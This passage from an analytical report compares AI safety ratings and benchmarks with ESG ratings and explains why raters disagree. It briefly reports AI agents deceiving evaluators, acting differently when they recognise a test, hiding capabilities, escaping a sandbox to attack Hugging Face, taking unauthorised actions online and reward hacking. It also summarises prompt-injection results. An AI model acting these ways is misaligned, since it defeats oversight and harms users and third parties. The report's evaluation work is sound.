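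MLCommons and Gray Swan both keep test questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from judging whether the questions are fair or realistic. A good result on one test does not guarantee a good result on another. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places on Gray Swan's cheating test, but Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

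### When a model recognises the test

Keeping test questions private stops a model from memorising the answers, but it does not prevent evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested. The model's score may then be a poor guide to its behaviour outside tests.

The invented figures below show how this can reverse a ranking. Model A recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those, while Model B recognises none. Neither model mistakes ordinary work for a test.

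| | Cheats when it recognises a test | Cheats otherwise | Rate in the test | Rate in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 20% | 4.8% | 20% |
| Model B | – | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A buyer who relied on the test would choose model A, which appears about twice as honest as model B but is actually half as honest. Running the test more times would not help, because it would only estimate the wrong number more precisely. If more capable models are better at spotting tests, which seems likely, the error will also tend to inflate the scores of the most advanced developers' models.

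Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may take risks it would avoid if it thought real people could get hurt. That makes it harder to interpret the attacks that GPT-6 Astra carried out in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations. Capability tests can mislead too, because advanced systems may hide dangerous capabilities. Stelling and colleagues list this possibility among the reasons AI risk is harder to manage than risk in older industries.

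Raters can make their tests look more like ordinary work, and they can compare test results with records of what the model does for customers. The comparison is the better check because it doesn't depend on disguising the test, but most of those records are available only to the developer.

### Management processes

An auditor who certifies a company to ISO/IEC 42001 examines who is responsible for its AI systems, how it assesses risks, and whether it reviews its own work and corrects problems. The company either gets the certificate or doesn't, without a score. The certificate covers a stated scope, so a buyer has to check that the scope includes the product.

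The standard sets no limit on how often a model may give dangerous answers, so a certified company's model can still do badly in tests. Good management probably prevents some failures, such as an incident report going unread because no one was assigned to read it. The certificate is therefore modest evidence about the company and weak evidence about the model.

AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, combines requirements for a company's procedures with technical tests of the agent. This measures behaviour more directly than a review of procedures alone, but testing has its own weaknesses, including the possibility that the agent recognises a test. Many companies that sell agents build them on another developer's model. A certificate for such an agent is evidence about the finished product and does not rate the developer of the underlying model. If the company switches models, the old test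 results may no longer apply.

### Inside the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index uses nearly all these kinds of evidence. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and benchmark results up to June 3, and surveyed the nine companies, five of which responded. The staff sorted the material into 37 indicators across six domains, including current harms and existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future systems). The seven reviewers then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. The institute converted the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0), averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66, and Mistral lowest, with 0.33.

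Only four of the 37 indicators are safety benchmark results. Most of the others concern policies, disclosures, research and the existence of outside tests. One records whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and another whether it endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company's position on that call may reveal something about its attitude to risk, but it doesn't measure how the company's products behave. Buyers will learn more about products from the grade for current harms than from the overall score, of which that grade makes up one sixth.

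The institute says that it cannot verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". A false claim can earn as much credit as a true one unless a journalist or an employee exposes it. Reviewers also cannot see some important practices, such as how much a company spends on protecting its models from theft, and they cannot easily tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. When companies had published almost nothing about whistleblowing, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation.

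The reviewers used outside evidence where they had it. They judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. A score based only on documents would not have reflected this. Reviewers also lowered the grades of companies that did well on benchmarks but had a record of real harm. Expert judgment is the index's main advantage over a checklist.

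The same freedom makes the grades harder to interpret. The institute sets no fixed weights within a domain, so reviewers who agree on the facts can still give different grades. If a company deserves an A for its benchmark results and an F for its handling of incidents, a reviewer who gives the benchmarks three quarters of the weight would award 3.0, a B. One who gives the incidents three quarters would award 1.0, a D. The institute publishes the average of the reviewers' grades and some of their comments, but keeps the individual grades confidential.

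The way scores are converted to letters affected OpenAI's grade. In the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 2.31 and a C+. In July 2026 it got 2.28, and its letter in the summary table fell to a C. A C+ is worth 2.3, and the table seems to use the highest letter that each company's score reaches, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. Rounding to the nearest letter would have left it with a C+, which is the letter it has in the report's discussion of the results.

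Between the two editions, the institute added two indicators, on serious incidents and on military uses of AI, and a new reviewer joined the panel. If five reviewers grade each domain, replacing one with someone who grades a single step lower throughout (a C instead of a C+, for example) lowers the overall score by 0.06, twice as much as OpenAI's score fell. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI became slightly less safe or the reviewers became slightly stricter.

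Readers could estimate the margin of error from the reviewers' individual grades. Suppose five reviewers' grades in a domain typically differed from their average by half a point. The overall score would have a standard error of about 0.09 if each reviewer's strictness varied independently from one domain to the next, and about 0.22 if a strict reviewer was strict in every domain. Either error would be much larger than a change of 0.03 but much smaller than the gap of more than two points between Anthropic and Mistral. The error in a comparison between editions would be smaller to the extent that the same people graded both. The institute could publish the spread of grades in each domain without revealing who gave which.

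### What a valid score would predict

Checking whether a score predicts something the rater did not already know is a stronger test of validity than arguing that the criteria are sensible. Each rating would have to predict something different.

| Rating | What a good result should predict |
|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues' framework scores | The company keeps its commitments, for instance by publishing test results when it said it would |
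| Wan and colleagues' transparency scores | Later leaks, lawsuits and inspections turn up few important facts that the company had withheld |
| FAR.AI's cost estimates | Attackers with other tools also find the model expensive to break |
| Gray Swan's cheating rates | The agent seldom cheats in customers' ordinary work |
| AILuminate grades | Users seldom get hazardous answers in real conversations |
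| ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certificates | Certified companies have fewer failures than similar companies without a certificate |
| Future of Life Institute grades | The company causes fewer serious incidents for a given amount of use, or handles them better |

There seems to be no published check of any of these ratings against later incidents. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this gap when they suggest that better frameworks could make AI substantially safer, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". The Future of Life Institute already uses past incidents to set its grades, so only what happens after a review can confirm them.

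Two incidents came soon after the July edition's evidence closed. In July, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents from both companies had taken unauthorised actions online during a UK evaluation. These two developers had the highest grades. That is awkward for the index but hardly refutes it, since neither incident shows what a low-graded company's agents would have done in the same position. The leading developers also have some of the most capable agents, which can get further when they misbehave.

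A proper check would need many incidents and a fair way to compare them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. That is too few to rank nine developers with any confidence. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 user reports, with 121 in its most severe category. Nobody has verified the reports, and an AI classifier labelled them. They come from sites popular with programmers, so they probably reflect problems with coding agents more than anything else.

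Raw incident counts would mislead even if every report were accurate. An agent that causes one severe incident per million tasks would produce 100 incidents over 100 million tasks. An agent that causes one per 200,000 tasks would produce 25 over 5 million tasks. The first agent would have four times as many incidents, even though its rate per task is one-fifth as high. To correct for this, researchers need to know how much people use each model, but Wan and colleagues found that usage data is among the subjects companies disclose least about.

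The small number of developers also makes it hard to test whether grades predict incidents. With nine companies, the rank correlation between grades and later incident rates would have to reach about 0.7 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Tests of individual models provide more data. Gray Swan has already tested 20 models for cheating and releases new results as models appear. Within months, researchers could compare its rates with how often the same agents cheat in customers' work.

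Raters cannot wait for enough disasters to check their scores for the most severe risks, but they can check narrower predictions. For example, a second team with different tools could attack the four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard and see whether it finds the same ones easy to break.

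## Why ESG ratings disagree, and what the disagreement costs

A buyer who cannot check a safety score against later events can at least compare it with other raters' scores. Investors have done this for years with ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance conduct. A rating might cover a company's carbon emissions, factory injury rate and board independence. The earliest ESG rater started in France in 1983, and its early market included faith-based organisations. Mainstream fund managers now use the ratings to compare companies, and the fund managers usually pay for them, not the rated companies. In a 2020 survey cited by Kumar, Hiremath and colleagues in a commentary for the London School of Economics, about 55% of respondents said they used ESG ratings to judge companies' conduct. Most investors treat the ratings as one input among many.

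### How far the raters disagree

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compares the 2014 ratings from six prominent raters (KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI) for the 924 companies that all six covered. The correlation between two raters' scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship, ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The paper gives a correlation of 0.99 for credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to default.

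With a correlation of 0.54, two raters can still disagree widely about the same company. If scores follow a bell curve, a company that scores 1.5 standard deviations above one rater's average, which is in that rater's top 10%, has about a one in six chance of being below average with another rater. Berg and colleagues found such cases in their data and concluded that investors would struggle to tell a leader from an average performer.

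The disagreement is an even bigger problem for investors who want only the best companies. A 2020 draft of *Aggregate Confusion* found that each rater's top fifth contained about 184 companies, but only 15 were in the top fifth of all six. Random scoring would almost certainly have produced none, so the raters do agree to some extent.

Credit raters have an easier job than ESG raters. They all try to estimate how likely a borrower is to default, companies report their finances under mature standards, and raters can later check whether the borrower defaulted. ESG raters must first decide what counts as good conduct, and no later event shows which of them was right.

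### Scope, measurement and weight

Two ESG raters can differ in what they include (scope), in how they assess it (measurement) and in how much each part counts (weight). One rater may consider lobbying while another ignores it. Both may consider labour practices, but one looks at staff turnover and the other at court cases. They may also assess the same things in the same way but disagree on whether labour practices matter more than lobbying.

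To measure how much each source contributes to the disagreement, Berg and colleagues had to make six incompatible rating systems comparable. Moody's ESG used 38 indicators, while Refinitiv used 282. The researchers sorted all 709 indicators into 64 categories, creating a category whenever at least two raters measured the same attribute. The water category, for example, includes Refinitiv's indicator for water recycling and KLD's for water stress. Only ten categories had indicators from all six raters.

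They then averaged each rater's indicators within a category to get a category score, and estimated the weights that best reproduced the rater's overall ratings. This simple weighted sum accounted for between 79% and 99% of the variation in each rater's ratings, so it is a good approximation of what the raters do. With scores and weights in hand, the gap between two ratings of the same company splits exactly into three parts:

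rating A − rating B = scope + measurement + weight

- **Scope** is the sum of score × weight over the categories that only A covers, minus the same sum for the categories that only B covers.
- **Measurement** is the sum, over the shared categories, of (A's score − B's score) × a common weight.
- **Weight** is the sum, over the shared categories, of A's score × (A's weight − the common weight), minus B's score × (B's weight − the common weight).

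The common weights are those that best fit both raters' ratings at once. In the invented example below, they are halfway between the two raters' own weights. A score of 0 means average, and 1 means one standard deviation better than average.

| Category | A's score | A's weight | B's score | B's weight | Common weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Labour practices | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
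| Lobbying | 1.0 | 0.2 | – | – | – |
| Taxes | – | – | −1.0 | 0.2 | – |

Rater A gives the company 0.9 (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.2) and rater B gives it −0.4 (0 − 0.2 − 0.2), a gap of 1.3.

1. Scope contributes 0.4. Lobbying adds 0.2 to A's rating, and taxes take 0.2 off B's.
2. Measurement contributes 0.8. The raters are one point apart on both water and labour practices, so the gap is 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3.
3. Weight contributes 0.1. A's weights raise its rating by 0.05 compared with the common weights, and B's weights lower its rating by 0.05.

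The gap between the two raters would shrink only from 1.3 to 1.2 if they agreed on weights, and it would still be 0.9 if they instead dropped lobbying and taxes from their ratings.

The 2020 draft uses the example of Barrick Gold, which Refinitiv rated above average and KLD well below. Scope accounted for 0.41 of the 1.60 gap between the ratings, measurement for 0.77 and weight for 0.42. The raters' different scores for executive pay alone made up about a third of the whole gap.

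Berg and colleagues repeated the calculation for every company and every pair of raters. On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the variation in the gaps, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. These shares varied widely between pairs. Scope accounted for 81% of the divergence between KLD and MSCI, which belong to the same company and probably use similar data. Measurement accounted for 79% of the divergence between Moody's ESG and Refinitiv.

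The most secure of these results is that weight matters little. When the researchers used a different statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weight still had little effect. The split between scope and measurement also depends on how broad the categories are. If only identical indicators counted as measuring the same thing, the raters would have nothing in common and all the divergence would come from scope. With 26 broader categories from an outside standards body, measurement's share rose to 60%.

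Raters can also disagree because they compare a company with different peers. *Peer Groups Matter* (2026) argues that for ratings to become comparable, raters must harmonise how they classify industries and choose peer groups, as well as how they measure conduct. An online retailer with large data centres might look wasteful next to other retailers but efficient next to technology companies, even if every rater has the same figure for its electricity use.

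### The rater effect

Berg and colleagues found that some of a rater's errors are correlated across categories, so they cancel out less in the overall rating than random errors would. A company that gets a high score from a rater in one category tends to get higher scores from that rater in other categories than other raters' scores would suggest. They call this the rater effect, which psychologists know as the halo effect.

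The researchers measured this by testing how well they could predict category scores. The company being rated explained 22% of the variation, and the company and rater together explained 38%. Because the researchers had put all the raters on the same scale, the increase came from raters favouring particular companies, not from some raters being stricter with everyone. The rater still explained an extra 15% of the variation after the researchers allowed for each company being better in some categories than in others.

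One possible cause is that raters assign analysts to companies instead of to categories. An analyst who admires a company's environmental record may then read an ambiguous labour policy generously. A rater's methods could have the same effect without any favouritism. If one rater treats missing data as a bad sign and another does not, a company that discloses little will score lower with the first rater in every category.

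A reader who sees good scores in ten categories may therefore have far fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence. At S&P Global, a tenth of the categories explained 75% of the variation in overall ratings. A rater could reduce the effect by having one analyst score every company on labour practices and another score every company on water, though each analyst would then know less about any one company.

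### Why more disclosure can increase disagreement

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, found that ESG ratings tend to diverge when companies disclose more. Share analysts' forecasts and credit ratings tend to converge with more disclosure, and ESG ratings should too if raters disagree because they lack information.

Their 2019 working paper covers three raters and 5,637 companies between 2004 and 2016. Raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, including when the researchers compared the same company at different times. Companies choose how much to disclose, so something else might have caused both the disclosure and the disagreement. The researchers therefore looked at countries and stock exchanges that made ESG disclosure compulsory at different times. Disagreement about the affected companies rose relative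 to disagreement about companies the rules didn't cover.

Their explanation is that raters fill gaps in similar ways. When a company publishes nothing on an issue, raters all tend to assume the worst if the issue is important and the industry average if it is minor. Once the company publishes an injury rate, each rater has to judge whether the rate is good or bad for that kind of business. The published article, *Why is corporate virtue in the eye of the beholder?*, adds that raters disagree more about outcomes than about policies. Raters can more easily agree that a company has a safety policy than that its injury record is acceptable.

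Ratings can become more accurate even as raters disagree more. Suppose a company's true score for workplace safety is 30, but it publishes nothing, so three raters all give it the industry average of 50. They agree, but each is wrong by 20 points. After the company publishes its injury figures, they give it 20, 30 and 45. They now disagree, but their average error has fallen to about 8 points.

The working paper also found that raters disagreed most about companies with the lowest average ratings, followed by those with the highest. These are the companies investors most want to identify, either to avoid the worst or to buy the best.

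### What noise costs

Noise in a rating makes any real benefit of good conduct look smaller than it is. Some companies with high scores have earned them and others have been lucky. The true gap in conduct between high scorers and low scorers is therefore smaller than the gap in their scores, and so is any difference in returns that conduct causes. If the errors are random:

measured effect = true effect × signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

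where signal is the part of the score that reflects true conduct. If half the variance is noise, a researcher will find only half the true effect.

In *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns*, Berg, Koelbel and colleagues (2022) tried to correct for this using seven raters' scores for 1,297 companies from 2015 to 2020. The average correlation between the raters was only 0.36. The researchers predicted each rater's score from the other raters' scores, then compared the predictions with share returns. One rater's random mistakes do not help predict another's score, so the predictions mainly reflect what the raters have in common.

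After the correction, the estimated link between ratings and returns was typically 2.1 times as strong, which implies that about half the variance in a typical rater's scores was noise. The share ranged from 24% for one rater to 98.5% for another. The link was positive, but the researchers expect it to turn negative over a longer period, because investors who favour well-behaved companies should push up those companies' share prices and so reduce future returns. The correction for noise applies whether the link is positive or negative.

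Noise also reduces the reward for improving. If half the variance in scores is noise, a sensible investor treats a company that scores 10 points above average as about 5 points better than average. Suppose investors pay $1 for each point by which they believe a company's conduct has improved, and a 10-point improvement costs the company $7. The company would gain $3 by improving if scores were accurate, but would lose $2 with scores this noisy. Even if its score rose by the full 10 points, investors would credit it with only 5.

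Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon point out that companies also get conflicting messages about which improvements raters will reward. A board that ties its chief executive's pay to one rating may raise the company's score without improving its conduct.

### When averaging helps

An investor with several noisy ratings can average them. If the raters measure the same thing and make independent errors, the errors tend to cancel out. Averaging does not remove errors that raters share because they use the same data or fill gaps in the same way.

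The table shows how much of the variance in an average rating is signal in two invented cases. In both, the correlation between any two raters is 0.54. In one case, everything the raters have in common is signal. In the other, signal makes up 34% of the variance in each rater's scores, and a shared error makes up another 20%.

| Ratings averaged | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
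| 1 | 54% | 34% |
| 3 | 78% | 49% |
| 6 | 88% | 55% |
| No limit | 100% | 63% |

An investor who saw only the ratings could not tell which case applied, because the correlations are the same in both. Shared errors are a concern for ESG ratings. *The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023) reports that the data provider Trucost had estimated 80% of its figures for companies' direct emissions and emissions from purchased energy, because the companies had not reported them. Raters who rely on the same estimates will share any errors in them.

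*ESG Confusion and Stock Returns* includes a test of whether different groups of raters lead to the same corrected result. The test usually rejected Moody's as a predictor of the other raters' scores, and the researchers believe this is most probably because its errors overlap with theirs. But the test can miss an error that affects all the raters in the same way.

Averaging also works badly when some raters are much noisier than others. Putting a rating that is 80% signal and one that is 10% signal on the same scale and averaging them with equal weight gives a result that is only 57% signal. The investor would do better to use the more accurate rating alone, but has to know which one it is.

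### Why good ratings may disagree

Azarmsa and Shapiro show in *The Market for ESG Ratings* (2026) that the raters that disagree most can be the most informative. In their model, an investor is considering a project that may be good or bad in each of two unrelated categories, such as pollution and the treatment of workers. Two raters have limited resources, so each can either specialise and learn everything about one category, or generalise and recognise good performance in each category half the time. A rater never mistakes bad performance for good.

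In their example, a project is equally likely to perform well or badly in each of two categories. The investor gains 220 from a project that performs well in both and loses 80 from any other.

1. If each rater specialises in a different category, the investor learns everything and funds every project that is good in both. A quarter of projects are, so the ratings are worth 55 (220/4).
2. If both raters generalise, at least one of them recognises good performance in a given category three quarters of the time. The investor therefore identifies only 9/16 of the projects that are good in both, and the ratings are worth about 31.

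The specialists' ratings have a correlation of zero, because how much a project pollutes is unrelated to how it treats workers. The generalists' ratings have a correlation of one third, but they are worth much less to the investor. Someone who judged the two markets by how well the raters agreed would therefore mistakenly choose the generalists.

Competition can lead raters to generalise anyway. If the investor cares three times as much about conduct, a project that is good in both categories is worth 420, and any other loses 480. Knowing that a project is good in one category no longer justifies funding it, since the other category is as likely to be bad as good, so a specialist's rating is worthless to an investor who doesn't also buy the other one. A generalist's rating is worth something by itself, which makes it easier to charge for, so both raters generalise. The investor therefore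 gets less information because conduct matters more. Greenwashing (making a company's conduct look better than it is) can have the same effect, because suspicious investors want good news in every category before they invest.

Investors may also want different things from a rating. Kumar and colleagues note that some care about a company's effect on the environment, while others care about how environmental change affects the company's value. A seaside hotel chain with low emissions could deserve a high rating on the first measure and a low rating on the second. Kumar and colleagues argue that India's strict licensing of ESG raters led several established global firms to leave, which gave investors fewer perspectives. Azarmsa and Shapiro likewise warn that shared methods could make ratings more correlated while reducing the information investors get.

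A low correlation is therefore not enough to show that a ratings market is failing. But specialisation does not explain most of the disagreement that Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found. Azarmsa and Shapiro acknowledge that most ESG raters generalise, and they link specialisation to scope, which contributed 38% of the divergence. They also show that it can be efficient for raters to use different data on the same category, so some measurement divergence may be useful too, though they do not claim this for plain error. Their model assumes that raters are honest and that the investor sees separate scores for each category. An investor who treated one specialist's rating as a rating of the whole company could badly misjudge it.

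### Disagreements about values and about facts

Two people who know everything about a company can still disagree about how good it is if one cares more about its emissions and the other about its workers. More evidence would not settle this, and Berg, Jay and colleagues argue that regulators should not try to settle it by imposing a single formula. They also point out that a weighted average allows trades that many people would reject. A company that scores 60 for its treatment of women and 20 for its treatment of LGBTQ+ staff, for an average of 40, could keep that average by treating women worse and LGBTQ+ staff better.

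Other disagreements are about facts. Whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board is a matter of public record, yet Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found a correlation of only 0.59 between raters on this question. At least one rater must have been wrong, out of date or using an odd definition. Berg, Jay and colleagues want regulators to standardise what companies disclose and to make raters explain their methods. Any remaining disagreement would then be "divergence in opinion, not disagreement about facts". Disclosure can increase disagreement, so a rise in correlations would be a poor test of whether the reform had worked.

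Many measurement disagreements fall between the two. If one rater judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by court cases, both can have their facts right and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about which evidence better shows how a company treats its workers. Research could help settle that, for example by testing which measure better predicts what workers later report in confidential surveys. The 56% that measurement contributes is therefore not the share of disagreement due to factual error.

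Raters can deal with differences in values by publishing their category scores and letting readers choose the weights. This is easy to do, and it lets readers reject trade-offs like the one between two groups of staff. But differences in weights accounted for only 6% of the divergence, so two readers who chose identical weights but relied on different raters would still disagree about most of the same companies.

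## How far AI safety ratings agree with one another

Three raters scored the same five AI developers in 2025. The Future of Life Institute graded each company's overall safety practices, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored its written safety framework, and Wan and colleagues counted what it disclosed. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute graded all five again. That month FAR.AI published estimates of how much an attacker would have to spend to break the safeguards on models from four of the five.

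| Company | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Framework score, 2025 | Transparency rank among the five, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Cost of breaking safeguards, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 34% | 1 | 2.66 | over $14,000 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 33% | 3 | 2.28 | over $14,000 |
| Google | 2.08 | 20% | 2 | 2.01 | under $300 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 16% | 5 | 0.65 | $58 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 21% | 4 | 1.32 | – |

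A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). The calculation below compares the December index with the framework scores.

1. The index ranks the companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta. The framework scores rank them Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI.
2. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same rank in both. Google and xAI each differ by one place, and Meta by two.
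3. The squares of these differences add up to 6 (0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 4).
4. For n companies, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n × (n² − 1)). Here that is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7.

The transparency ranks have a correlation of 0.8 with the December index and 0.7 with the framework scores. Both figures are higher than the average of 0.54 for ESG ratings, but five companies are too few to show much. Of the 120 ways to order five companies, 14 have a correlation of at least 0.7 with any given ranking, so two raters who ordered the companies at random would agree at least that closely about 12% of the time.

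Most of the agreement comes from Anthropic and OpenAI ranking at the top of both lists. Among the other three companies, the correlation is −0.5. Tiny differences in score also have a large effect on the correlation. The December index put xAI above Meta by 0.07 of a grade point, and the framework scores put Meta above Google by one percentage point. If both of those orderings were reversed, the correlation would be 1.

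The measured agreement also depends on the dates of the ratings. Meta overtook xAI in the index between December and July. Comparing the July grades with the older framework scores gives a correlation of 0.9, which could wrongly suggest that the two raters had come to agree more about the same evidence.

### Same order, different distances

The July index and FAR.AI's estimates rank the four companies they both cover in the same order, except that FAR.AI could not separate the top two. A rank correlation would therefore be close to 1. But the two raters disagree about Google in a way that would matter to a buyer.

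Google scores close to OpenAI in the institute's rating but closer to xAI in FAR.AI's. The institute gave OpenAI and Google a C each, 0.27 points apart, with xAI far behind. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI estimated that breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost less than $300, at most about five times as much as breaking xAI's Grok 4.5. Breaking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would cost at least 46 times as much as breaking Gemini.

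Both raters could be right, because FAR.AI tested resistance to one kind of misuse, whereas the institute considered 37 indicators. Even the institute's grade for current harms, also a C for both companies, covers privacy, military work and the marking of AI-generated content, and the institute praised Google for its watermarks. Timing may also explain some of the gap. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so its reviewers may have judged earlier models than those FAR.AI attacked.

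### Borrowed agreement

Agreement between two ratings is weaker evidence for either one if they share inputs. The Future of Life Institute grades companies' safety frameworks using indicators developed by SaferAI, which also gave the institute the evidence behind SaferAI's own scores. If SaferAI had missed a passage in a company's framework, both ratings could be less accurate. The institute also draws on AI Lab Watch, a separate project that rates developers, for its record of companies' safety research.

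The institute's reviewers still do their own grading, and their results differ from SaferAI's. In December they gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the same C+ for their frameworks, although SaferAI had scored Google's at 20% and the other two at 33% and 34%. They gave Meta a D+, well below Google, while SaferAI scored Meta slightly higher than Google. The framework grades correlate with SaferAI's scores at only 0.58, lower than the overall grades do, but this figure is very rough because there are so many ties.

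Frameworks are also only one of the index's six domains. Judging by the published letter grades, the top three companies would probably stay in the same order without that domain. The index's borrowing from SaferAI therefore explains little of the overall agreement.

All three of the 2025 ratings also depend heavily on what companies publish, so a company that documents its work well can do well in all three, whether or not it behaves better. Anthropic and OpenAI also came out ahead in FAR.AI's tests, which is more informative than if they had topped another document-based rating, because FAR.AI's attacks do not depend on what companies publish.

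### Four tests of the same agents

Tests of models give better evidence on agreement than ratings of companies, because there are many more models than companies. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models through four existing tests in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*.

- AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks at a user's request.
- AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure whether instructions hidden in the material an agent reads can hijack it, which is known as prompt injection.
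- ODCV-Bench measures whether an agent breaks ethical or legal rules when it is under pressure to meet a target.

The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which compares several rankings at once. The calculation starts by adding up each model's ranks across the tests. Eleven models had results on all four tests, so perfect agreement would give the safest model a total of 4 and the least safe a total of 44. If the rankings had nothing in common, the totals would cluster around the average of 24. W is the sum of the totals' squared distances from that average, divided by the largest sum possible, so it runs from 0 to 1.

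Li and colleagues report a W of 0.10. Four random rankings would give 0.25 on average, so the tests agreed no better than chance. The exact figure depends on how ties are treated, because 10 of the 11 models scored zero on InjecAgent. If tied models share a rank, the published scores give a W of about 0.19, still below 0.25.

Some of the disagreement is noise, since ten of the 11 models had unsafe scores between 0.04 and 0.20 on AgentHarm, and a sample of 50 tasks is too small to separate most of them reliably. But noise cannot explain the largest reversals. Grok 4.20 was the worst model on AgentHarm, with an unsafe score of 0.74, and the best on AgentDojo, where 40% of the attacks on it succeeded. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest on AgentHarm, yet every attack on them in AgentDojo succeeded. Li and colleagues suggest that these very capable agents follow all instructions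 well, including the attacker's.

### A trade-off that disappeared

Comparisons between a few models can also suggest relationships that aren't there. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared AgentHarm with R-Judge, which tests how well a model judges whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe. Among the first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records tended to do worse on AgentHarm (a correlation of −0.64), which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. Across all 18 models eventually compared, the correlation was +0.02.

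The researchers then drew random groups of seven from the 18, and a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The correlation for all 18 is also uncertain, because leaving out a single developer's models could move it to anywhere between −0.22 and +0.39. The Future of Life Institute rates only nine companies, so a striking pattern in its grades could easily be due to chance in which companies it covers.

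The choice of score within a test can also change how models rank. R-Judge's main score rewards models for flagging unsafe records but gives no direct credit for recognising safe ones. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 and beat five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. If the score instead averaged accuracy on safe and unsafe records, the program would get 0.5, the same as guessing.

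### Capability tests agree and safety tests often do not

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison, covering 53 models and 56 tests. The researchers grouped tests intended to measure the same thing, such as reasoning or bias, and checked whether they ranked the models in a similar order. Tests of the same capability consistently did, but tests of the same kind of safety were often weakly correlated. For refusing harmful requests, detecting unsafe content and avoiding bias, the correlation between two tests was frequently close to zero or negative.

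Capability tests may agree partly because they all measure one general ability. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as with other reasoning tests. A buyer who sees one capability score can therefore guess the others fairly well. Desai and colleagues found no similar pattern across safety tests, so a single safety score is a much poorer summary of a model's safety.

Some safety tests seem to measure capability instead. In one question from a widely used test of social bias, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on this test correlated more strongly with their scores on reasoning tests than with their scores on other bias tests.

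The testing method also affects the results. Scores for racial bias and gender bias from the same test were more alike than scores for gender bias from two different tests. This resembles the rater effect in ESG ratings. Tests that use an AI model as the judge also resembled one another more than tests of the same concept did. Two safety scores may therefore agree because the raters used similar methods, even if they measured different things.

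### The same answers with different scores

Most large safety tests consist of a set of prompts and a method for deciding whether each answer is unsafe. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took the prompts from five popular tests and scored the answers to each set with all five tests' methods. They generated each answer only once, so any difference between two scores for the same answers came from the scoring method.

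The results for one set of prompts, from a test called ForbiddenQuestions, show how large the differences can be.

| Scoring method | What makes an answer unsafe | Share of answers judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | It provides some level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | It is specific and convincing | about 45% |
| HarmEval | It raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | It complies with a request that violates policy | about 29% |
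| JailbreakBench | It contains specific harmful details | about 12% |

Changing the scoring method generally moved the results more than changing the prompts, though with only 13 models the researchers call this suggestive.

A strict method can still rank models in the same order as a lenient one, and the rankings were stable at the extremes. Gemma 2 was among the three safest models under every combination of prompts and scoring that the researchers used for ranking. Two of the three models whose refusals had been deliberately removed were always among the four least safe. In the middle, a model adapted for finance ranged over nine places. Including the three modified models in a set of 13 made the bottom of the ranking unusually easy to identify, so rankings of ordinary commercial models might be less stable at the extremes.

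### Choosing a judge

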